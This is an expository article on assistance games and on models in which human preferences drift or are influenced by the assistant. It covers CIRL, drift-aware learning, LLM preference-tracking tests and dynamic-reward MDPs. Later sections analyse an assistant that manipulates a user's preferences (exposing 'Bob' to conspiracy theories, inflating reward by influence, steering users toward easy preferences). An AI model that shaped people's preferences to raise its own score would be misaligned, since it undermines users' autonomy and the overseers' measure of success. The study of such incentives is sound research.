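# Changing and influenceable human rewards in assistance games

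## Assistance games and the assumption of a fixed reward

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each action and outcome. The machine has to infer this function from what the person does. The standard model assumes that the reward function never changes, so it cannot represent the fact that people change what they want, sometimes because of the system that is helping them.

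Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace assistance games to two earlier works. Fern and colleagues (2014) proposed a "hidden-goal" decision model in which the person is part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player who can choose to teach the machine. Their motive was that the right objective for a machine is hard to write down. For instance, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the machine's objective throughout is the person's reward, which nobody writes down and which the machine is uncertain about at the start.

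### Decisions and beliefs

The model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an agent that makes a series of choices. At each step the world is in a state s and the agent picks an action a. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R assigns the step a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps, where H is the horizon. Other authors use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so that distant rewards count for less.

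An MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden part of the state, and updates it as evidence comes in. In the example used in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and the robot cooking with them does not know which. Suppose the robot starts at even odds, and expects someone making soup to reach for tomatoes first 80% of the time and someone making a sandwich to do so by mistake 10% of the time. If the person reaches for tomatoes first, the robot's belief in soup rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

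### The 2016 definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an assistance game a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. They call the machine the "robot", though "assistant" is now more common. They define the game by the following items.

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of the next world state, given the current one and both actions.
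- Θ is a set of "possible static reward parameters, only observed by" the person. One member of the set, θ, describes what this particular person wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that goes to both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter together.
- γ is the discount factor.

The game begins with one draw from P₀, which sets the initial state s₀ and the reward parameter θ. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀ and so know which values were likely. At each step after the draw, the players observe the state, act, receive the same reward and see each other's action. T then determines the next state, but θ stays the same. Malik and colleagues include this assumption in their transition formula as the factor 1(θ = θ′), which equals one if θ is unchanged after the step and zero otherwise, so the probability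 that the person's reward changes is zero.

The static-reward assumption is that a person's θ does not change over time, and a broad prior over θ does not relax it. An assistant can be very unsure which θ the person has and still be certain that it will be the same tomorrow. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related but more radical objection, that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has but cannot represent doubt about whether the person has one at all. The problem of changing preferences is narrower, because it arises even if the person always has a definite θ, which may be different on Friday from what it was on Monday.

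Researchers still typically assume that the reward parameter θ is fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where θ is the blueprint of the house and can take more than 10⁴⁰⁰ values. Their formal model draws θ once, together with the starting state. With a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from about 245 per house to about 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. Each participant built the same house five times in a row, so θ was also fixed in the human study. The results are good evidence that assistance games can scale, but they don't show how the assistant would perform if a builder changed the design partway through.

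### What a fixed θ makes possible

Assuming a fixed reward simplifies learning because the assistant then has a single correct reward parameter, θ, to learn. Each time the person acts, the assistant multiplies its belief in each candidate θ by the probability that someone with that θ would have acted this way, then rescales its beliefs so they sum to one. Early actions count as much as later ones because they are all evidence about the same θ.

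A fixed θ also makes the shared payoff well defined over time. The same θ applies at every step, so the total reward of a pair of policies is one number, and any two pairs can be ranked by it. In models where θ changes, the person may rank the pairs differently under different values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the common payoff gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so designers don't have to write either into the objective.

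The largest gain is computational. Two cooperating players with private information usually face a far harder problem than one player does, because each must track the other's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. Known methods for the general case take time that grows doubly exponentially. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which the person sees once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players can see, picks the assistant's action, and gives the person a rule such as "if you want soup, take tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, take bread". They prove that every assistance game is equivalent to a single-agent POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states. In the kitchen, three ingredients with zero to two units of each give 27 states, and two recipes bring the number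 of hidden states to 27 × 2 = 54.

It follows that the assistant's belief about θ is a sufficient statistic. The assistant can play optimally using only the current state and its current belief, without a record of past actions.

The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations at each step. With four actions per player, that is 64 combinations in the two-recipe kitchen, and it would be about 4.2 million with ten recipes. Malik and colleagues reduced this number to |Aᴿ|, here four, by computing the person's best reply during planning instead of searching over every possible rule. Their method also drops the requirement that the person be perfectly rational, but it keeps θ fixed.

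### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper includes a game small enough to solve by hand. A person and an assistant make office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the person cares about paperclips relative to staples:

reward = θ · (paperclips) + (1 − θ) · (staples)

The person moves first and makes two items in any mix. The assistant, having watched, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. An assistant that knew θ would compare these values:

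| θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **72** | 50 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 50 | **72** |

The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever the person wants. Specializing is worth more only when the preference is strong enough, with θ below 4/9 or above 5/9.

The real assistant knows only what the person made. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. Suppose also that every value of θ was initially equally likely. If the person makes two staples, the assistant can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3. Since the reward is linear in θ, the assistant does best by acting as though θ were 1/6, the average of that range. It therefore makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75.

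The person can do better still by considering what the assistant will infer from their choice. For someone with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so they would make staples if they ignored the assistant. The assistant would then make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the assistant makes the mixed batch and the total is 51. In the optimal solution, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554) makes one of each, whereas a person who considered only their own two items would do so only at exactly 0.5. Signaling θ on the first move is worthwhile because the same θ determines the value of the assistant's batch on the second.

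### What counts as a change in θ

Suppose this person has always made paperclips but makes staples today. Their preferences may have changed, so that they now care more about staples. They may have heard that paperclips jam the copier, which would change their beliefs but not their tastes. They may have been in a bad mood and grabbed whatever was closest. Or the paperclip drawer may be full, so that one more would be of little use, which is satiation. The office game cannot represent satiation because its formula values the ninetieth paperclip as highly as the first. A richer model could record the full drawer in the world state s without changing θ.

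Methods that learn rewards from behavior tend not to distinguish among these. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) identifies their common assumption that people act almost optimally for "a set of stationary preferences". The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, θ is the reward parameters, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. The formula has no term for the person's beliefs or feelings. If a mistaken belief changes someone's behavior in a regular way, the fitting procedure can attribute the change to random error or to θ. Random error explains a regular pattern poorly, so the procedure may attribute it to θ. As Carroll and colleagues note, such a procedure may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose.

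Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a milder case, in which a person does not yet know which coffee they like and orders a different one each morning to find out. An assistant that assumes the person already knows will misread these experiments as preferences. The person's taste may stay constant while they learn what it is.

Better statistics may not be enough to separate these factors. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a person's biases cannot, in general, be learned from behavior. They therefore let θ stand for the person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything internal that affects how the person evaluates an action, and define the reward function as whatever the best available learning method would report if someone ran it on the person now. They do not think a changed belief should ordinarily count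 as a changed reward, and they find it debatable whether refusing a second breakfast straight after the first should. But their definition counts such cases as reward changes whenever the learning method cannot separate them out. Separating them is not purely technical either, because a designer who models beliefs explicitly still has to decide whether to score the assistant by what the person thinks of the outcome or by what they would think if their beliefs were correct. Under the first option, a useful lie can raise the score.

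The assumption that θ is fixed may be a fair approximation for a cooking session or even a year if θ covers only settled values, but it can be false within hours if θ covers everything that current methods would pick up. Either way, it fails over a long enough relationship, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis lists changing preferences among the problems left for future work.

The assumption that θ is fixed can fail in two ways. Drift is change in θ that does not depend on what the assistant does. If the office worker's θ moves from 0.2 to 0.8 between the two moves, the assistant still makes 90 staples because what it learned about θ is out of date. Those staples are now worth 18, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 72. Influence is a difference between how θ changes under the assistant's policy and how it would have changed had the assistant done nothing. θ then depends partly on the assistant's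 choices, and an assistant that can move a person's θ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the best attainable reward from 50 to 72.

Recent theory suggests that drift and influence differ in difficulty as well as in kind. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which θ may change every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so θ can drift but the players cannot influence it. The paper gives efficient algorithms for which the players' total reward falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

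The guarantee no longer holds if an adversary can choose each θ after seeing the history of play. In a game where the person has ten possible preferences but only nine signals, and the players score a point when the assistant names the right preference, the best fixed code in hindsight succeeds in at least 90% of rounds. The adversary can always choose a preference that the players will convey correctly with probability at most one half. On average, they therefore score at least 0.4 points per round less than the best fixed code, however long they play, and cannot reach even 63% of its score. This is a worst case, since ordinary people's preferences don't change in order to defeat their assistant, and we can infer little from it about how hard a typical influenceable person would be to help. But a guarantee proved for drifting preferences does not automatically extend to preferences that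 respond to the assistant.

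## Learning preferences that drift on their own

An assistant that assumes a fixed θ fails when preferences drift, either because it has stopped learning by the time the preference changes or because it is still learning but gives old evidence too much weight.

In the paperclips-and-staples game, the assistant stops learning too early. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into a learning phase, in which the assistant watches the person, and a deployment phase, in which it acts alone and gets no more evidence. In the earlier example, θ moves between the phases and the value of 90 staples falls from 72 to 18, but the assistant cannot correct its mistake during deployment. An assistant that knew about the risk could hedge by making the mixed batch, which is worth 50 whether or not θ has moved. But if d is the chance that θ has moved to 0.8, then 90 staples are worth 72 − 54d on average,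 so hedging is better only when d is above about 41%. Below that, acting on the old preference is still the better choice, and the assistant can only improve on it by observing the person again.

### Updating a belief that can go out of date

An assistant that keeps observing a person will still be slow to notice a change in their preferences if it is a static learner, meaning it assumes that θ never changes. Suppose θ is either 0.2 (the person prefers staples) or 0.8 (paperclips), and that at each step the person makes one item, which matches their preference 80% of the time. A staple is then four times as likely if the person prefers staples, and a paperclip four times as likely if they prefer paperclips, so a static learner multiplies its odds on staples by four when it sees a staple and divides them by four when it sees a paperclip. Ten staples in a row take it from even odds to 4¹⁰,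 or about a million to one. If the person then comes to prefer paperclips, the learner needs to see ten paperclips to get back to even odds. A hundred consistent observations would take a hundred contrary ones to undo, so the longer the person's preference has stayed the same, the longer the assistant takes to notice that it has changed.

A learner that allows for drift adds one step. If the preference switches with probability h at each step, and the learner's belief in staples was p, then before it looks at the new item its belief should be

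p′ = (1 − h) · p + h · (1 − p)

It then multiplies or divides the odds by four as before. With h at 5%, the two learners compare as follows:

| Evidence so far | Static learner's belief in staples | Belief with a 5% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 staples | 99.9999% | 98.3% |
| then 1 paperclip | 99.9996% | 78% |
| then 2 paperclips | 99.998% | 43% |
| then 3 paperclips | 99.99% | 16% |

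The drift-aware learner reverses its estimate after two contrary observations. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, show that its update rule is optimal when the probability of a switch, h, is the same at every step. They also show that the odds a learner carries into the next step can never exceed (1 − h)/h. When h is 5%, the limit is 19 to 1, however long and consistent the history. The learner is identical to the static learner when h is zero, and earlier observations tell it nothing about the current preference when h is 50%.

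People also seem to learn in roughly this way. In one of the experiments by Glaze and colleagues, participants guessed which of two triangles had produced a star, while the source switched between the triangles at a rate they didn't know. For 43 of 48 participants, a model whose switching rate could vary between blocks of trials fitted their choices better than one that ignored differences between blocks.

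This flexibility prevents the learner from ever becoming certain, so it must keep asking. Without new evidence, its belief moves a tenth of the way back toward 50% at every step. An assistant that was 98.3% sure of staples would be less than 59% sure after 16 steps without new evidence, and the mixed batch would then be the better choice. The assistant will also sometimes infer a change in preference when there was none. Someone whose preference never changes still makes the wrong item one time in five, so there is a 4% chance that any two consecutive items are both wrong, which is enough to overturn the belief. Glaze and colleagues find that this trade-off between adaptability and stability is most severe when each piece of evidence is weak.

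*HabitusMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for language-model agents, treats memory as a belief about a user's changing state, with the same predict-then-update rule. The rule motivates the design, but the system does not compute the probabilities. The paper also distinguishes relevance from evidence. If someone asks for something to do at the weekend, an old note that they like gardening becomes more relevant but no more likely to still be true.

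### Telling a change from noise

The worked example assumed that the learner knew the chance of a switch and the chance of a slip, but a real assistant has to estimate both. Piray and Daw (2021) explain in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* that a learner should give recent evidence more weight the faster the hidden quantity changes, and less weight the noisier each observation is. Both change and noise make observations more surprising, so a learner that misjudges one tends to misjudge the other.

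*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* includes simulations of a learner with no concept of noise and another with no concept of change. The first learned faster as noise increased, when it should have slowed down. The second learned more slowly as changes became more frequent, when it should have sped up. An assistant that assumes a fixed θ is like the second learner, because it can only explain a real change in the human's preferences as a run of mistakes.

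The order of the observations helps to separate change from noise. According to *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, a study of human learning, change raises the correlation between one outcome and the next, while noise lowers it. Suppose a person makes five staples and then five paperclips. A static learner ends at even odds, whatever the order of the ten items. The learner with a 5% switching rate ends up 97% sure of paperclips. If the same items alternate, starting with a staple, it ends up only 63% sure of paperclips.

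The distinction is harder to draw with real people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 such choices, and participants could complete up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

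On average, these participants changed their answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. They changed it least often when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and more often when the features were more evenly divided. These figures combine repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so they don't measure the rate of drift. Keswani and colleagues found a more direct sign of drift when they fitted simple statistical models to each person's answers in each session. A person's models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

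Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the answers. They split the participants at the median on two measures: how consistently a person answered the repeated choices and how well the person's session-by-session models agreed. Models trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Some gap is inevitable because anyone who answers partly at random is hard to predict, so a better test for drift is whether predictions get worse with time. When a model learned from one of an unstable person's sessions and predicted the later ones, its errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four cases, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance.

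Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. Better measurement can help separate noise from change. If people contradict themselves as often within an hour as they do across a week, the contradictions are probably noise, and only the excess across the week is evidence of change. But a steady change caused by fatigue would also produce this excess, and statistics cannot determine whether an assistant should follow a given change.

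### People who are still learning what they like

A person's choices can also change systematically while θ stays the same, because the person is still learning what θ is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this case. A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among several "arms", like those of slot machines, without knowing how much reward each one tends to give. In the assistive version, the person requests an arm, and the assistant pulls either that arm or another. The person then sees the reward, while the assistant sees only the requests. The rewards represent how much the person enjoys each option, so neither the person nor the assistant knows θ at the start.

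If the person already knew which arm was best and only occasionally requested another by mistake, the assistant could always pull the arm requested most often, and its total expected loss would stay finite however long they played. If the person is still learning, the same rule can fail forever. Suppose one arm has a known value, the other is untested, and the person always requests whichever has given the best rewards so far. The person and the assistant can both settle on the known arm and then never try the other, even if it is better. Unlike a random slip, this mistake can persist because the person gets no new evidence to correct it.

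The paper proves that a different assistant avoids this problem. It keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most. As long as the person requests the arm with the best record more often than any other, the share of rounds spent on inferior arms falls to zero. The assistant helps by making the person try arms they would have neglected.

The experiments used simulated people and bandit problems with four arms and 50 rounds. An assistant that correctly modeled a mostly greedy learner raised the total reward by 2.13 points compared with no help, while one that assumed the person already knew their preferences lowered it by 3.95. This assumption made the assistant worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner. But modeling the person as a learner isn't sufficient, because the mostly greedy learner gained only from an assistant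 trained on that exact strategy and did worse than with no help when the assistant was trained on any of the other four.

Some weaker learners were easier to help than the best ones. One simulated person repeated a request after a reward and switched at random after a failure. This strategy works poorly without help, but the assistant can tell from every request whether the last pull produced a reward. With help, this person's total loss relative to always choosing the best arm was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

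An assistant for someone like this has to consider at least three explanations for a surprising choice: the person slipped, their taste changed, or they are trying something out. It should not assume, as the drift-aware learner would, that each new request is a new preference.

### How language models handle a change

Recent tests suggest that language models often miss changes in preference. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often ordinary events change what people want. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants described new experiences they were planning. For each one, they rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure is not adjusted for how much such ratings move when nothing has happened,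 so part of it may be noise.

They used this rate to generate six-month conversation histories for 360 simulated users. A user might mention becoming a chief executive, for example, without adding that they now want direct advice instead of Socratic questions. The test then offers five possible replies to a later request. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one. For all 25 models in the main test, this outdated reply made up more than the 25% of wrong answers expected if errors were evenly spread, but the average was only 29.2%. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The questions were hard, since Li and colleagues kept only those that five models got wrong without the history. The best of the 25 models answered 52.8% correctly.

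In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, so the models didn't have to search for the evidence. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use a new preference once they were told about it, but they often failed to infer it from the event. The inference was usually possible, since the majority of human annotators chose the intended new preference on 87% of the 60 questions they were given. A constant h in the update rule is a poor model of such people, because the chance of a switch should jump when a person mentions a new job or a diagnosis.

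Better search doesn't solve this. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten conversation turns that a search tool ranked most relevant, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 40–42%. These tools retrieve text that resembles the question, so they can miss a message about a new job when the question is about conversational style.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, tested faster changes in preference, within a single lesson. Their tutor has two teaching styles, direct explanation and guiding questions, and a small classifier picks one after each reply from a simulated student. In each of 1,000 lessons, the student's preferred style switched once without warning, between the second and seventh turn. The classifier had trained only on students whose preferences stayed the same.

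Before the switch, 84.9% of student replies contained no objection. The share fell to 62.5% at the switch, when the tutor could not yet have known about it, and recovered to 74.3% on the next turn. Shen and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the classifier adapts. But the share recovered by about as much for tutors locked into one style, from 62.7% to 73.7% with direct explanation and from 57.8% to 67.9% with guiding questions. Much of the recovery must therefore have another cause, perhaps that any tutor can respond to a complaint it has just read.

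The classifier's choices of style are more direct evidence. It picked the newly preferred style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of the 1,000 lessons, and in 338 it never picked that style after the switch. Some of those 338 left it little time, since each lesson had only eight tutor turns. Over the whole lesson, the tutor still did better than either fixed style, with 76.7% of replies free of objections, compared with 71.4% and 66.4%. A version given advance information about the switch reached 79.2%.

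### Guarantees when preferences are fixed in advance

These systems have no guarantee limiting how much drift can hurt performance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide one for their repeated game, in which the person's preference θ can drift but is not affected by play. In each of T rounds, the person sees the current θ and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

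The guarantee concerns what the paper calls assistance regret:

regret = α · (the most that any fixed pair of policies would have earned) − (what the players earned)

The pair works like a code, with one rule that gives the person an action for each preference and another that gives the assistant a response to each action. A fixed code still works when the preference drifts, because the person sends a new signal every round. The two players have to learn the code, but the assistant never has to remember θ or guess whether it has changed. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, whereas in the 2016 game its policy depends only on states and actions. So the result does not cover an assistant that must act for a long time on old evidence, as in the office game's deployment phase.

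The factor α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, because finding the best code is too hard. With ten preferences, nine signals and ten responses, there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. The problem contains the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Each of the assistant's responses corresponds to the set of preferences it satisfies, and the number of signals limits how many responses the code can use. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best coverage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to learning in assistance games.

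In this method, the person runs an algorithm that plans for both players, then follows their own half of the plan. For each of the person's actions, the assistant keeps a separate record of which responses have worked. Regret depends on how good the plans are, how often they change and how quickly the assistant catches up. The person should therefore keep to a stable code, and the assistant should adapt quickly when the code changes.

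With this method, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the players agree beforehand on a table that lets the person communicate a new code through a sequence of actions, regret grows at about √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds without the table and four times as many with it. Both results require the person to follow an algorithm, which few users of an assistant would do.

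### When preferences respond to play

This guarantee provably fails against an adversary who reacts to play, in the earlier game of ten preferences and nine signals and in any other version with N preferences and N − 1 signals, where N is at least three.

In hindsight, a good code always exists. One of the N preferences must have come up in at most T/N rounds. The players could have ignored it and given each of the others its own signal, which would have earned at least T · (N − 1)/N.

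During play, the adversary can limit the person and the assistant to at most a one-half chance of conveying the preference correctly in each round. It knows the history, so it can calculate the probability of each player's choices, which are independent given that history. If any of the first N − 1 preferences would be conveyed correctly at most half the time, the adversary picks it. Otherwise, each of those preferences has a signal that the assistant interprets as that preference with probability above one half. No signal can do this for two preferences, so these preferences account for all N − 1 signals. The adversary then picks the last preference, because the assistant will interpret any signal the person sends as something else more than half the time.

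The regret against the best code is therefore at least

T · (N − 1)/N − T/2 = T · (N − 2)/(2N)

The total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the players never catch up. The shortfall per round is at least one sixth of a point with three preferences and approaches one half as the number of preferences grows. With five or more preferences, the players cannot reliably reach 63% of what the best code would earn.

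A person under influence may behave differently from this adversary, which always moves to the preference that the players are least able to convey. Someone who spends months with a music recommender is more likely to come to prefer what it plays, which would make them easier to serve. Assistance regret would not penalize this, because it compares the players with the best code for the preferences that actually occurred, even if the assistant helped cause those preferences. An assistant that steered everyone toward one easily satisfied preference could have almost no regret. Detecting such steering requires a model of how θ would have changed if the assistant had acted differently.

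## Models in which the reward function itself can change

To describe such steering, a model has to include the effect of the assistant's actions on θ. Carroll and colleagues add this effect to the ordinary MDP. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S is the set of world states.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters that the person might have at some time.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant.
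- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next world state is s′ and the person's next reward parameter is θ′, given the current state, the current parameter and the assistant's action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ. Each gives the value that someone with that θ places on the assistant taking action a in state s and the world moving to s′.

A single function T covers both the world and the person because each can change the other. Suppose an assistant books a week of hiking for someone who has never hiked. The booking changes s, the week may change θ, and the new θ may affect what the person does next. The booking has no direct effect on θ, but it can still influence the person by changing the world around them. If θ′ always equals θ, the static-reward assumption holds. If the assistant's actions can't change the probabilities of θ's future course,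 θ can only drift, and Carroll and colleagues call the reward "uninfluenceable".

A DR-MDP's family of reward functions can represent how a person with one θ would judge events that happen while they have another. For example, someone who has quit smoking can say what they would want a friend to do if they started again. After a relapse, they might judge the same help differently, and the DR-MDP can include both judgments.

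### When no policy is best for every θ

Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected value of

R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (over all H steps)

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if the person might come to have it under at least one policy. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it does best when θ is used to score every step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. Reward functions can differ without causing ambiguity, as long as they share an optimal policy.

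In the paper's main example, an assistant can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The world has only one state. At each step the assistant either shows Bob the material, which gives him the reward parameter θ_influenced, or does nothing, which gives him θ_natural. He starts with θ_natural, and his two reward functions are:

| Bob's reward parameter | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
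|---|---|---|
| θ_natural | 10 | −100 |
| θ_influenced | −100 | 100 |

With θ_natural, Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, while with θ_influenced he wants it always to show them, even if he were to stop believing. The best policy is therefore to do nothing at every step if judged by θ_natural, but to influence him at every step if judged by θ_influenced, so the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous.

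The ambiguity doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It would remain if each −100 were −1, and would disappear only if both versions of Bob preferred the same action. Carroll and colleagues chose values they thought Bob might report if someone asked him, in each state of mind, to rate the assistant's options.

### Putting θ into the state

The state of an MDP can include anything relevant to the decision, so it can include θ. With the pair (s, θ) as the state, a single reward function that depends on both never has to change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this formulation either assumes a particular objective or leaves the objective open.

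The simplest choice is to score each step by the θ the person has at that moment, an objective called real-time reward. But θ can change during a step. When the assistant first influences Bob, its action is worth −100 by the θ he had before and 100 by the θ he has after. Using the later θ would favor influencing him even if there were only one step.

Using the θ at the start of each step can produce a policy that every version of the person rejects. In another example from the paper, doing nothing again gives the person one parameter, θ₁, and influence gives them another, θ₂:

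| Reward parameter | Assistant does nothing | Assistant influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 5 | 0 |
| θ₂ | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of the person always prefer that the assistant do nothing, so there is no normative ambiguity. Suppose the person starts with θ₁ and the game lasts three steps. Doing nothing throughout earns 15 in real-time reward. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, the highest possible total. Yet under θ₁ alone, this plan scores 5 and doing nothing scores 15, and under θ₂ alone, the plan scores 65 and doing nothing scores 75.

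The second row of the table is the first row plus 20, so the person's preferences between the two actions never change. The assistant gains only because influence makes the numbers larger. A method that infers rewards from choices could not detect the extra 20, because adding the same amount to the value of every option does not change how likely the person is to choose each one.

One could defend the plan by saying that the larger numbers mean a happier person. This requires θ₁ and θ₂ to use a common scale, which real-time reward assumes. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect the person's autonomy, since both versions of the person agree about what the assistant should do.

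If the objector instead leaves the reward function open, the proposal is correct but doesn't help. Let U be any rule that gives a number to a whole course of events, including every state, action and θ along the way. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any such U, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. They construct it by storing the full history in the state, paying no reward until the end, and then paying U. With Bob and three steps, three choices of U give:

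| Assistant's actions | Every step scored by θ_natural | Every step scored by θ_influenced | Each step scored by Bob's θ at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing three times | **30** | −300 | 30 |
| Influences Bob three times | −300 | **300** | **100** |

These are three ordinary MDPs with the same states and transitions that differ only in the final reward. The theorem guarantees that each exists, but someone still has to choose one. Storing the history in the state can also make the number of states very large. This example has 15 possible histories of up to three steps and about two billion of up to 30. Some objectives need much less information. Real-time reward, for example, needs only the current θ.

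Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function that takes all their different selves into account and so determines U. They argue that even if it existed, nobody could measure it. That would require either a learning method that corrects for every bias and change in what people report, or a person in a state of mind so ideal that their reports need no correction.

Other models of changing preferences also require a choice of objective. According to Carroll and colleagues, Dean and Morgenstern suggest aiming for preferences that stay the same in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), while a 2022 model by Curmei and colleagues is mainly descriptive. In a DR-MDP, one could aim for stability simply by subtracting a point whenever θ changes. The assistant would then leave Bob alone if he began with θ_natural. If he began as a conspiracy theorist,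 it would keep showing him the material, because stopping would change him back.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as a control problem in which a system's actions change both the world and the person's preferences. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, whereas a DR-MDP has a single θ. This division makes it easier to describe an assistant that satisfies a craving but undermines a long-term commitment. Kanwal and Tran also judge a system by the path that preferences take, which they want to be coherent, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. A rule U can include such requirements because it scores the whole course of θ, but a designer would have to define them and decide how much weight to give each.

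### Two problems with the same mathematics

Carroll and colleagues also argue that the right objective may not be identifiable from the mathematics of a problem, even if there is a right one. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired and would object. Her reward functions are:

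| Diana's reward parameter | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges her |
|---|---|---|
| θ_tired | 10 | −100 |
| θ_energized | −100 | 100 |

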